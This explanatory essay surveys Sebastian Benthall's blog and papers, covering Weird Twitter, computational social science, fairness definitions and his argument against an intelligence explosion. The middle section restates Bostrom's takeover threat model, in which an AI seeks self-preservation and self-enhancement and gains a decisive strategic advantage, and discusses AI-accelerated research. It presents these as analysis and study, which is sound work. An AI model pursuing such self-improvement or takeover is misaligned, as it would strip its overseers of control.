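# Sebastian Benthall's blog Digifesto: writing on AI, ethics and law

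## The blog, its author and the ideas behind it

Digifesto is the personal blog of Sebastian Benthall, an information scientist at New York University School of Law who writes about artificial intelligence, privacy, ethics and the power of technology companies. *Weird Twitter*, an entry in the internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme, dates one Digifesto post to August 2012, so the blog is at least that old. Benthall's subjects have since moved from online communities to machine intelligence, fairness in algorithms and the legal duties of AI systems. He keeps returning to the question of how much of the good or harm a computing system does comes from the algorithm, and how much comes from the people, data and institutions around it.

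Benthall worked in software before he turned to research. In 2011 he managed GeoNode, an open source system for cataloguing and sharing geographic data, at OpenGeo. That year he and Peñate gave a conference talk on spatial data infrastructure (SDI), *Designing a better SDI*, which described the project's work with the World Bank, the United Nations and Harvard University (Benthall and Peñate, 2011). They said that writing the software was hard enough, but that a successful project also has to organise a community, persuade its partners to adopt a shared mission and invest in its users' experience.

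He then earned a doctorate in information management and systems at the University of California, Berkeley. His dissertation, *Context, Causality, and Information Flow* (2018), covers privacy engineering, information security and the economics of data. It starts from the problem that people who build technical infrastructure face social and legal expectations that are hard to turn into code or a business plan. Benthall is now research director and a senior research fellow at NYU's Information Law Institute, where he applies computational economics and multi-agent systems (models of many interacting decision-makers) to data protection and AI governance.

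The Information Law Institute's *People* page lists the National Science Foundation, the US defence research agency DARPA, the Sloan Foundation, the Future of Life Foundation and Microsoft as funders of Benthall's work. According to the acknowledgements in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024), the institute's fellows programme, which Microsoft partly funds, supported his work on the paper. Microsoft is the kind of large technology company whose power he criticises, so its funding, if anything, gives him a reason to soften that criticism.

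### Weird Twitter

The best-documented early posts on Digifesto concern "Weird Twitter", a loose group of Twitter users who wrote absurd or poetic messages with deliberately bad spelling and punctuation. Another user had coined the name by March 2012. In an August post titled "Field notes and PSA: Weird Twitter", Benthall proposed a hypothesis about what the group was. He compared its messages to the spam poetry of an account called @Horse_ebooks, and thought that members cared about their scores on Favstar, a site that tracked how many people had marked a tweet as a favourite.

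On 16 October a user with nearly 10,000 followers circulated screenshots of the post. Twitter users mentioned "weird Twitter" more than 1,000 times that day, and many of those who wrote in the style complained about the term. Benthall replied at once with a second post, "Weird Twitter: The Symbolic Construction of Community through Iterative Reification". To reify an idea is to treat it as a thing, and he thought a group can come into existence because people keep talking as though it already had. His example was @hell_homer, a critic who was contacting other users whom the label might bother. Benthall wrote that this critic "autoreifies 'weird twitter' through his very acts of resistance", in a passage that appears in The Daily Dot's *"Weird Twitter" explained* (2012).

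This argument has some merit. The same critic called Benthall unqualified because he followed hardly any of the right accounts, and the writer in The Daily Dot noticed that this complaint makes sense only if there was a fairly settled list of who belonged. But the argument is also very hard to disprove, because it counts both accepting the label and protesting against it as evidence that the group exists. To tell a real community from a catchy name, Benthall would have needed some further evidence, such as how often these users replied to one another compared with everybody else.

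Two days later, Benthall published a third post, "'Weird Twitter' art experiment method notes and observations", in which he explained his academic interest in online communities and admitted using heavy scientific language to provoke people. (Know Your Meme applies this admission to both earlier posts, The Daily Dot only to the second.) He called the experiment "a wild success in terms of generating a significant reaction" and reported replies that ranged from random hate to direct confirmation that the phenomenon existed.

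Within three months the blog had published field notes, a half-serious piece of theory and a note on method, each partly a response to readers of the one before. Benthall has also treated more formal work as provisional. When he announced his paper on superintelligence, *Don't Fear the Reaper*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, he warned that the argument was more than a year old and asked readers how the debate had moved on since.

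### Scientific algorithms

Four years after the Twitter episode, Benthall defended a far more confident view of how to study society. In *Philosophy of Computational Social Science*, Benthall (2016) claimed that computational social science, which applies statistics and computer science to social data, has an objective validity that other social sciences lack.

He begins his argument by defining objectivity. He takes from Immanuel Kant the idea that knowledge is objective when it does not depend on the peculiarities of any one person's mind, and from Charles Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, the idea that truth is what rational investigators would ideally agree on over time. Both ideas require only that different people who reason properly reach the same conclusions, not that anyone has a God's-eye view of the world.

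Mathematics meets this standard very well. In the early twentieth century, mathematicians came to require that proofs have a finite number of mechanically repeatable steps within a formal system. Algorithms are repeatable in the same way, so any person or machine that takes the same steps from the same starting point gets the same result. Statistics connects these formal methods to the world. In Bayesian inference, a reasoner holds some degree of belief in each hypothesis and revises it as data come in. Given enough data, and assumptions that Benthall admits are substantial, those beliefs converge on the truth. He calls algorithms that do this kind of inference "scientific algorithms", and they are supposed to make the field objective.

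A repeatable result can still be false. If a thousand people run the same program on the same skewed sample, they all get the same wrong answer. Benthall partly concedes this when he discusses theorists of situated knowledge, such as Donna Haraway, who hold that what people know depends on their position in society. He accepts that any individual's data are finite and biased by position, but answers that science gradually overcomes the bias by checking arguments and collecting and processing more data. However, more data from the same skewed source will not help. Benthall (2017) made this point himself soon afterwards in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, where he observed that a successful Bayesian update on a biased sample can make predictions worse.

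He has less patience with critics who treat scientific results as one more interpretation. His main example is an article by danah boyd and Kate Crawford, who had written that work with "Big Data" remains subjective. Drawing on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, Benthall complains of a rhetorical trick in this literature. A critic calls facts "artificial", lets the audience think this means they are false, and when challenged, retreats to the truism that people produce facts through a social process. The complaint is fair against anyone who argues like that, but it does not refute the modest version of boyd and Crawford's claim, that somebody has to interpret the output, and Benthall concedes as much.

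The paper ends with predictions. Larger data sets will expose some findings from small ones as noise and reduce others to general laws, so social science will shrink into a narrow, deep field like physics, with little room for narrative. Fewer people will understand it. Meanwhile, data scientists in companies and governments will use it for social control, and citizens will distrust an expertise they cannot follow. Benthall expected this to cause a crisis of democracy, and his remedy was to teach everyone computational statistics, as societies once taught everyone to read.

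He was much less enthusiastic about restrictions. When the legal scholar Frank Pasquale objected to algorithms too complex for lawyers to understand, Benthall replied that complex problems do not have simple solutions. He wrote that stopping data scientists from studying public data would one day look like denying a person the right to see and think. That view fits poorly with his later work on privacy, which builds on the idea that information should flow according to the norms of its social context, even when somebody could learn a lot by ignoring them.

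Universal education also leaves half of the problem unsolved, because a citizen who understands statistics but has no data is still at a disadvantage against a company that has both. Benthall came to hold a similar view. In his 2019 paper *Situated Information Flow Theory*, he argued that what a piece of data means depends on the causal structure behind it, and that this structure has to be learned from aggregate data. The firms that hold this data therefore know things that the individuals in it do not, which is one reason such firms are opaque and hard to regulate.

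### Horkheimer and Arendt

The 2016 paper also had to answer an older criticism, that this kind of science gives people better means to their goals but contributes nothing to deciding what those goals should be. Reasoning about the means to an end without examining the end is usually called instrumental reason. A bank reasons instrumentally when it works out the most profitable way to lend without asking whether the loans do its borrowers any good.

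Max Horkheimer, a German philosopher and a central figure in the Frankfurt School of social theory, made this charge in *Eclipse of Reason* (1947). As Benthall presents the book, Horkheimer saw a disastrous merger of formalised reason, which would lead people to forget how to reason naturally for themselves, and pragmatism, which is indifferent to its ends and would lead people to forget to reason about what is truly moral. In this broadly Marxist picture, technology is a form of capital with a logic of its own, and it will enslave people if nobody restrains it. Horkheimer made a related economic argument in a book with his colleague Theodor Adorno. According to The New York Review of Books, they held that capitalist firms are compelled to maximise profits regardless of the consequences.

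Benthall's own account of objectivity rests on formal proof and Peirce's pragmatism, so he had strong reason to respond to this. He gave two replies.

The first is historical. Benthall argued that the fear of instrumental science came out of post-war Germany, when nuclear physics was alarming everyone, and that it would be a mistake to carry it over to computation and statistics. This argument is weak, because the origin of a worry does not show that the worry is mistaken. The history also fits Horkheimer badly, since he published *Eclipse of Reason* with Oxford University Press during the Frankfurt School's American exile. *The Eclipse of Reason and the End of the Frankfurt School* (Schmidt, 2007) recounts the end of that period. By Benthall's own account, Horkheimer's target was formalised reason, and computation is about as pure a case of that as one could find. The reply works better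 against Martin Heidegger, whose 1954 essay on technology Benthall discusses alongside Horkheimer's book.

Benthall's other, more interesting reply was that nothing prevents computational social science from studying ends as well as means. He wrote that a mathematical ethics with the certainty of a proof would be the most wonderful discovery the field could hope for. But studying values doesn't justify them. Even a survey that established what a million people care about, and how strongly, could not establish that they are right to care about it. To answer Horkheimer, Benthall would need the mathematical ethics itself, which was only a hope in 2016.

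Two years later, in *Critical reflections on FAT* 2018*, Benthall (2018) returned to Horkheimer but used neither of his earlier replies. The essay discusses the first FAT* conference, held in New York, on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Many researchers there were translating ethical demands into mathematics, much as he had wished. Their field had found that the various definitions of fairness conflict, and he concluded that the choice among them is political and has no compelling scientific answer.

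Benthall did not fully agree with Horkheimer, however. Horkheimer had expected formal reason to produce a world dominated by industrial power and indifferent to what is right or good, but many of the computer scientists in Benthall's essay sincerely wanted to design better systems. Benthall made a narrower claim that is easier to test. He placed the problem in the companies, which respond to profit, regulation and consumers whatever their engineers believe.

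In the same essay, Benthall cites *The Human Condition* (1958) by the political theorist Hannah Arendt for her concern about the power of scientists who speak an obscure mathematical language and so escape democratic scrutiny. Very few citizens can dispute a theorem the way they can dispute a law, which they can read. The worry resembles the democratic crisis Benthall predicted in 2016, but this time he doesn't mention teaching statistics as a remedy.

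His reason is that mathematics is universal and so cannot express political interests, which arise from people's real and particular situations. In 2016 he had treated that universality as the great merit of algorithms. The 2018 claim seems too strong. A lender's formula that counts one bad loan as ten times worse than one wrongly refused applicant expresses the lender's interest precisely, but the notation hides that interest from most of the people the formula affects. This is enough to support Arendt's point about scrutiny, and it leaves the practical question of who gets to inspect the formula and change its numbers.

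### Themes and papers by date

- **2012 to 2016, online communities and the study of society.** The Weird Twitter posts, followed by *Philosophy of Computational Social Science* (2016).
- **2015 to 2017, the intelligence explosion.** *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a machine able to improve itself could rapidly become far more intelligent than people.
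- **2018 onwards, fairness research and corporate power.** The essay on the FAT* conference (2018).
- **2018 to 2024, privacy and the flow of information.** The Berkeley dissertation (2018), *Situated Information Flow Theory* (2019) and *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024). Contextual integrity is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy is the flow of information according to the norms of its social context.
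- **2023 onwards, AI with legal duties.** Benthall and Shekman, in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on AI systems that act for organisations with a legal duty of loyalty and care towards the people they serve.

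## 2015 to 2017: the argument against an intelligence explosion

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom warned that a self-improving machine could decide the fate of the world. Benthall thought Bostrom had overlooked the possibility that a machine might become harder to improve as it becomes more intelligent. He made this case in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a paper with a 2015 copyright date that he circulated in 2017.

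### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Benthall reconstructs the route to one as a chain of propositions. More intelligence helps with almost any goal, so an intelligent system will try to become more intelligent whatever its final goal. Computers are physically easier to improve than brains. As the system becomes more intelligent, it gets better at improving itself, so its intelligence grows faster and faster in an intelligence explosion. The system then has a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a technological lead big enough to take over the world. Its goals probably differ from human values, so this would probably go very badly for people.

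Benthall provisionally accepts that a large enough lead would settle the world's fate, and he leaves aside whether the machine's goals would be bad. His target is the explosion, which Bostrom described with a short equation:

dI/dt = O/R

Here I is intelligence and dI/dt is the speed at which it rises. O is optimization power, the effort put into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. Doubling O doubles the speed, and doubling R halves it. Bostrom gave no units for these quantities. Benthall regretted this but kept the equation because it makes people's intuitions about self-improvement explicit.

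Benthall also narrowed the question to the tasks that help a machine become more intelligent, because those are the only ones it must be good at to set off an explosion. Bostrom had listed "cognitive superpowers" that would speed up a takeoff, such as hacking and technology research, and separately listed values that almost any agent would come to hold, such as self-preservation and cognitive enhancement. Benthall noticed that the two lists overlap. He described the danger as a system that confuses its power with its motives, which is close to the instrumental reason that Horkheimer feared. But a system with the goal of becoming more intelligent must also be able to improve quickly, and that depends on its recalcitrance.

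### When improvement gets harder

Benthall splits optimization power into two parts, aI + b. The first part is the system's own effort, which grows with its intelligence, and b is the effort of outsiders such as a team of researchers. If recalcitrance is a constant k, then

dI/dt = (aI + b)/k

and intelligence grows exponentially. Now suppose that recalcitrance also rises in a straight line with intelligence, as cI + d:

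dI/dt = (aI + b)/(cI + d)

As I becomes large, b and d become negligible and the speed approaches a/c. Intelligence then keeps rising at a constant rate, so there is no explosion.

Benthall says that the speed approaches a/c from below, which is true only when a/c is greater than b/d. If outsiders do most of the early work, growth can start fast and then slow down. For example, with a, c and d equal to 1 and b equal to 10, the speed is 5.5 when I is 1 and falls towards 1 as I increases. The error does not affect his conclusion, because growth is linear in the long run either way.

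How fast intelligence grows depends heavily on recalcitrance, R. Suppose there is no outside help, O = 0.1I, and intelligence starts at 1. If R = 1, intelligence at time t is e^(0.1t). If R = √I, then √I rises by 0.05 per unit of time, from 1 to 6 by t = 100, so intelligence reaches 36. If R = I, effort and resistance grow in proportion, and intelligence rises by 0.1 per unit of time.

| Recalcitrance | Growth | Intelligence at t = 100 |
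|---|---|---|
| R = 1/I | Hyperbolic | Already infinite at t = 10 |
| R = 1 | Exponential | About 22,000 |
| R = I to the power 0.1 | Polynomial | 1,024 |
| R = square root of I | Quadratic | 36 |
| R = I | Linear | 11 |

In the middle row, recalcitrance only doubles over the whole period, yet the final intelligence is about twenty times lower than with constant recalcitrance. This supports Benthall's view that nobody can forecast an explosion without a good account of recalcitrance. But there is also reason for caution, because the machine's intelligence in that row still grew a thousandfold, even though its growth was slower than exponential.

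The top row matters because Bostrom's model is closer to it than to the exponential case. The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that intelligence in Bostrom's model takes 7.5 months to double, but reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad also observes that exponential growth can be quite slow. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Benthall provisionally granted that any exponential growth in intelligence would be an explosion and lead to a decisive advantage, so he conceded more to Bostrom than he needed to.

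The missing units are also a problem for Benthall. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the progress of chess programs looks roughly linear in Elo ratings, the usual measure of a player's strength. But an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so the same progress is exponential in those odds. Similarly, a machine that gains one point a year on one scale of intelligence might double every year on another. The gap between 11 and 22,000 in the table therefore means little until somebody specifies what a unit of intelligence allows a machine to do.

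### Does recalcitrance rise?

Benthall expects recalcitrance to rise mainly because a system would find the easy improvements first and then have to search harder for each new one. He offered no data, but Thorstad has collected some from other fields. The number of drugs that American regulators approved per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and chips kept improving at their usual pace only because companies put far more people and money into the work. Thorstad argues that this decline comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so AI researchers would face it too.

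Some sympathetic readers also found Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance weak. In *superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a session of an online reading group on his book, one participant thought the case rested mainly on "overhangs", stocks of unused hardware and written material that a new system could exploit at once. The participant objected that these gains could be made only once and had probably been used up already. If so, the case for fast growth has to rest on an enormous increase in effort.

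That increase is a serious possibility and the main weakness in the argument from search costs. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) describes economic models in which AI does the research and each gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Suppose every doubling of efficiency takes 1.4 times as much work as the one before. The workforce also doubles each time, so each doubling takes only 0.7 times as long as the last, and growth speeds up even though ideas are getting harder to find.

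For an explosion to fail, research has to get harder faster than the supply of research effort grows. *Don't Fear the Reaper* gives no reason to think that it does. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the same comparison one of two necessary conditions for an explosion. The other is that research labour can substitute for computing power. If every experiment needs a large number of chips, a million extra AI researchers will mostly be waiting for chips.

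Benthall acknowledged that the equation was "not a decisive argument against intelligence explosion", and he then looked at one task in detail.

### The limits of prediction

Benthall chose prediction because it is useful for almost any goal and statisticians understand it well. Hacking, for instance, partly involves predicting how a computer network will respond. He reasoned that if a system cannot easily get better at prediction, it cannot undergo an intelligence explosion on its own.

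His model of a predicting machine is Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the machine's degree of belief in a hypothesis before it sees the data. P(D|H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(D) is the overall probability of the data across all hypotheses. P(H|D) is how strongly the machine should believe the hypothesis after seeing the data. Benthall finds four ways a machine could get better at updating its beliefs, and asks how far it could get with each by modifying itself.

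| What the machine improves | Best it can do | Recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | A perfect update | Infinite at the limit |
| Speed of the calculation | The limit of its hardware | Infinite at the limit |
| Prior | The true prior | Infinite, because it cannot alter it |
| Data | No bound | Unknown |

Many real programs only approximate Bayes' rule, so a machine could rewrite its own code to approximate it more accurately or faster, but it cannot do better than a perfect calculation or run faster than its chips allow. Benthall argues that the machine has no intelligent basis for changing its prior, which is by definition whatever it believes before it learns anything, so it could only arrive at a better one by luck. To get more data, the machine has to interact with the world, and how hard that is depends on the world.

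Benthall concluded that a machine needs faster hardware and better data above all to improve its predictions, and that it cannot get either just by analysing its own code. If both become harder to obtain as the machine grows, recalcitrance rises and the explosion fizzles out. In that case, he expected many AI systems to compete for resources, with no single one in control. The lesson he drew for policy was that regulators of computing hardware and data storage may matter more to the future of AI than the people who design algorithms. When he announced the paper on LessWrong, he said this was the paper's point, and that people worried about AI risk should turn from AI theory to how society organises the collection and retention of data.

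Benthall's argument depends heavily on the word "autonomous". His analysis applies best to an isolated machine with fixed chips and no new information. Bostrom doesn't restrict his machine in this way, and Benthall's own equation has a term for outside help. A system with an internet connection and some money could read more, run experiments and rent more computers. The table lists the recalcitrance of data as "unknown", so we cannot tell from it whether such a system would undergo an intelligence explosion.

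### Replies on LessWrong

Several readers of Benthall's announcement made a related objection. One wrote that he had shown only that self-improvement must stop somewhere, which most people already accepted, and then concluded that it would not happen. The important question is how hard improvement is near the human level. If the ceiling is far above that level, a machine could become extremely dangerous long before reaching it.

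Suppose the machine with R = 1 in the worked example has a ceiling at a million times its starting intelligence, and its recalcitrance is 1/(1 − I/1,000,000). This is close to 1 for most of the climb and becomes infinite at the ceiling, as in Benthall's table. At t = 100, the machine's intelligence is about 21,600, compared with 22,000 without a ceiling. Recalcitrance can therefore be infinite at the limit and still allow almost any amount of growth before it.

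Another commenter partly defended Benthall, agreeing that recalcitrance must rise with a system's capability because every exponential process in the real world eventually flattens out. But the commenter added that mould in a fridge and a nuclear explosion both follow that pattern and differ in scale.

One reader made a separate criticism about the prior, arguing that good priors are learned, either from experience or by optimising a system internally, and that much of intelligence consists of finding good approximations when data and memory are scarce. Benthall could reply to the first point that a prior that a machine has learned from earlier data belongs in the "data" row of his table. But then the prior's infinite recalcitrance matters much less, because it applies only to what the machine believed before it had seen any data, and a machine that has read a large library can come to hold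 very different beliefs.

The point about approximations is stronger. An ideal Bayesian reasoner already knows everything that follows from its data, so it gains nothing from thinking harder, but a real system can. A chess program that knows the rules has all the information it needs to play perfectly, yet it can still improve enormously by playing against itself. In Benthall's scheme this counts as greater accuracy or speed. He showed that a limit exists there, but not that any machine is near it.

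The same reader said that Benthall's argument works only if recalcitrance rises at least in proportion to intelligence. That condition is stricter than necessary, because in the worked example, recalcitrance that rose with the square root of intelligence reduced the result from 22,000 to 36. But it was fair of the reader to ask for evidence about the relevant range.

A third reader credited two other users, jimrandomh and dogiv, with the main objections, and thought the subtitle, "Refuting Bostrom's Superintelligence Argument", was hyperbole because Benthall himself says the argument is not decisive. This seems right. Benthall usefully showed that the argument for an intelligence explosion needs a premise about recalcitrance, and that Bostrom had not established it, but this doesn't justify Benthall's statement that concern about the scenario is "misplaced".

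Commenters also questioned his policy proposal. One asked how a government could restrict the hardware for advanced AI without restricting online games and company IT departments, and how it would stop other governments from going ahead. Another thought that limiting access to data would probably slow an intelligence explosion, but would be nearly impossible once a system was on the internet, which has far more material than the system could process.

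### Evidence from 2026

When Benthall wrote, self-improving AI was mostly a thought experiment. AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, which provides some evidence about whether his premises hold.

The most direct evidence on rising recalcitrance comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing budgets, staffing and surveys at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration,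 and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlights that METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, which is the finding that matters most for Benthall. If research effort and recalcitrance were already rising in step, as in the last row of the worked example, the pace would be constant. A doubling of the pace suggests that effort is currently rising faster than recalcitrance. Recalcitrance could still catch up later, because in Benthall's linear model the pace can rise for some time before it levels off.

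The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and only 1.4 times when they included models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. The process depends on Anthropic's staff, chips and data, which makes Benthall's conclusion about purely autonomous improvement less relevant, even if it is true.

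METR's work on "time horizons" is more relevant to the limits of prediction. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November. Horizons had doubled every four months in the original version, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the update, which added longer and more open-ended tasks, found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many solutions and learns from the ones that succeed. Computers can check answers in these fields, so the system can produce its own training data with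 little observation of the outside world. Benthall did not allow for this when he wrote that a system cannot collect data on its own.

His view holds up better on tasks where nobody can check the answer automatically. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Skills like these matter for choosing what to research next. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists them among the sceptics' best points, along with results showing that systems get worse when they train on their own output without any outside signal. But the survey notes that these results do not limit what AI can do under human direction.

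Even good measurements may not settle whether an explosion is under way. Ord shows that the answer depends on the entire course of growth, so a period of rising or falling returns is only weak evidence about what comes later. He also thinks time horizons are probably the wrong measure. A model that did every task in the test perfectly could have an infinite horizon and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

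Ord's own mathematics partly supports Benthall, though through a different argument. Self-improvement happens in steps, and each step takes time. Designing better software around a model may take seconds, training a new model takes months, and replacing the most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. Ord proves that intelligence cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the length of these steps shrinks towards zero quickly enough, which he considers very unlikely. He thinks growth could plausibly accelerate for a while, settle into a faster exponential and eventually level off, perhaps because of limits on hardware or training data.

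Ord does not find this reassuring. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year. That undermines Benthall's step from "no explosion" to "look elsewhere", because people could lose control of a process that is fast but not explosive. It also suggests that regulators could watch speed as well as hardware and data. Ord proposes that governments might require the leading companies to report how long each round of improvement takes.

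## 2018 to 2021: fairness research and the power of technology companies

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall told people who worry about AI to pay less attention to algorithms and more to whoever controls data and hardware. He soon gave similar advice to researchers who study discrimination by algorithms. In his essay on the first FAT* conference, which the website data-activism.net published in April 2018, Benthall praised their mathematics and their intentions, but thought they were offering "technical band-aids" for social and economic problems. (The essay does not mention a Digifesto version.)

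The conference took place at NYU's law school, and many of its committee chairs were law professors. One keynote speaker, Latanya Sweeney, argued that technology is the new policy, because automated systems make more and more decisions. Benthall noticed that few papers criticised the big technology companies directly, and that more examined software that city governments use. He admired some of this work, including a study of a hotline for reporting child mistreatment and a paper on the history and ideology of risk assessment in criminal sentencing.

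### Why definitions of fairness conflict

Benthall's argument starts from the mathematical finding that no algorithm can satisfy all twenty-one definitions of fairness that researchers had proposed. Many of these definitions are forms of group fairness, which requires some statistic of an algorithm's decisions, such as its error rate, to be equal across social groups.

Suppose a court uses a test to predict which defendants will be arrested again. Groups A and B have 100 defendants each. In each group, the test flags 80 percent of those who will be arrested again, and 80 percent of the people it flags are arrested again. By those two standards, it treats the groups equally.

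| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Future arrests | 50 | 20 |
| People the test flags correctly | 40 | 16 |
| People the test flags wrongly | 10 | 4 |
| People with no future arrest | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no future arrest whom the test flags. It is four times as high for group A as for group B.

A better test of the same kind would not remove the gap. Let p be the share of a group with a future arrest, f the share of those arrests that the test finds, and v the share of its flags that are right. Each correct flag then comes with (1 − v)/v wrong ones, so

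false positive rate = f × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

If f and v are the same for both groups, the rates can be equal only if p is also the same or the test makes no wrong flags or no correct ones. The court could lower group A's rate to 5 percent and keep its flags 80 percent accurate, but the test would find only 10 of the group's 50 future arrests. Or it could raise group B's rate to 20 percent by wrongly flagging 16 people, but then only half of its flags in that group would be right.

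Replacing the test with a judge would not help either. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) points out that the conflict affects any way of assigning risk to individuals, including human judgment.

The theorem leaves the choice among definitions open, as Benthall said, but facts about the harm each kind of error does can narrow it. Science can establish what those harms are, though not how to weigh them. If a flag sends someone to jail, wrong flags do serious harm, and there is a strong case for making them equally rare in both groups. If a flag instead gets someone a free ride to court, the people the test misses matter more.

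The conflict also depends on the groups having different arrest rates, so it matters why the rates differ. Arrests partly reflect where the police choose to look. Abebe and colleagues also note that many defendants miss court dates because they lack transport or are confused about the time and place. This supports Benthall's view that much of the problem lies outside the algorithm, and does so better than the number of competing definitions.

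Benthall found the impossibility results "perhaps disappointing", but Abebe and colleagues think they are useful to reformers because they show the limits of a whole category of policies at once. Technical experts can also tell governments that a plan will not work, as when a group told US immigration officials that no computational method could reliably predict whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society". The agency later abandoned the programme.

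### Facial recognition and progressive neoliberalism

Benthall's best example of a technical fix with unclear politics was a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They had found that commercial facial recognition worked less well on women and on people with darker skin, and they proudly told the conference that some companies had responded by improving their products. Some of the audience saw this as a victory for fair representation, while others found it hard to celebrate better automated surveillance. Benthall thought nobody could tell, without knowing how the technology would be used, whether it helped or harmed the people whose faces it recognised.

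He was right to separate accuracy from benefit, but was not the first to do so. Abebe and colleagues credit Nabil Hassein, who argued in 2017 that making facial recognition equally accurate across races is a different project from stopping the police from using it. They also cite Kevin Haggerty's warning about an earlier campaign against surveillance cameras, whose members had argued that the cameras did not work and so had few arguments against cameras that did.

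Benthall was too quick to suggest that this kind of activism may simply serve the powerful. Microsoft and IBM reported better accuracy after the study, but its finding also gave opponents of the technology a reason to object. Later research and campaigning led governments to limit or prohibit some uses, and several American cities banned police from using it.

To explain why the conference avoided such questions, Benthall used the philosopher Nancy Fraser's term "progressive neoliberalism", which describes an alliance between the innovation sector and identity-based activist movements. The facial recognition case fits this description quite well, since the companies got a better product and the researchers got better representation. But the sentencing paper questioned the whole purpose of risk assessment, so it fits badly. Benthall's description of the conference as a whole is an impression,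 not based on a count of the papers. He wanted the organisers to add a "J" for justice to the name, but did not say what research on justice would look like.

### Race without racial categories

Later that year, Benthall made a technical proposal in *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018), a paper he wrote with the sociologist Bruce Haynes for the next FAT* conference. They asked what it means for race to be a column in a fairness researcher's data.

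Researchers usually treat the race column in a dataset as a simple fact about each person. Benthall and Haynes argue that race is a status that society assigns, and that American institutions created the categories to rank people. The rules have changed repeatedly. The census counted "mulattoes" in 1870, added "quadroons" in 1890, and by 1930 classed anyone with any African ancestry as "Negro". In 1922 a court denied citizenship to a Japanese man because he was not Caucasian. A year later a court denied it to an Indian man who was Caucasian, on the ground that he was not white.

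The paper concludes that a system that uses these racial categories helps to entrench them, even if it uses them to reduce inequality. Benthall had made a similar claim about Weird Twitter, that critics made the group more real by objecting to it. The claim is more plausible here, because governments did write racial categories into law. But the paper offers no evidence that counting people by race to help them makes racial divisions worse. Comparing countries that do and do not collect such statistics would be a start.

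Leaving race out of a program's inputs doesn't ensure fairness either, because other information about a person, such as where they live, can stand in for race. COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, did not use race as an input, but ProPublica journalists found that it had a higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white ones. Facebook did not ask its users their race, but it could sort them by "ethnic affinity" from the pages and posts they engaged with. Advertisers could use these categories to exclude groups from housing advertisements, which is illegal.

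Benthall and Haynes therefore looked for a way to correct for racial inequality without using racial labels. They describe a cycle in which society assigns people to races, segregates them, gives the segregated groups different opportunities, and then treats the resulting inequality as a sign of racial difference. Their method looks for the segregation directly:

1. Record yes-or-no features of each person that influence how others classify them, such as appearance (perhaps from photographs), social class and national origin.
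2. Add up the features of everyone in each neighbourhood.
3. Use principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the combination of features that differs most between neighbourhoods.
4. Score each person on that combination, and use a cut-off to divide people into groups.
5. Use those groups instead of race in an ordinary fairness correction.

A second version replaces neighbourhoods with pairs of people connected in a social network. In both versions the groups can change as patterns of segregation change, so the designer does not have to impose American categories on another country.

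Benthall and Haynes did not implement or test the method. They suggested comparing its groups with people's recorded race. They accepted that a poor match could mean the system fails to address racial inequality, but said it could also reveal a form of discrimination that nobody had recognised. Somebody would then have to check whether the new groups are treated worse, because otherwise any result could count in the method's favour.

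The method could go wrong, for example, with four neighbourhoods of equal size, where two are 10 percent poor and two are 90 percent poor. In each pair, one neighbourhood is 30 percent dark-skinned and the other 70 percent. If the program compares these percentages, it divides people into rich and poor, because poverty varies most. A bank could then treat rich and poor applicants equally on average while still rejecting more of the darker-skinned applicants at every income. Skin colour would appear in the second-strongest combination, but somebody would have to decide to use it, which would require the idea of race.

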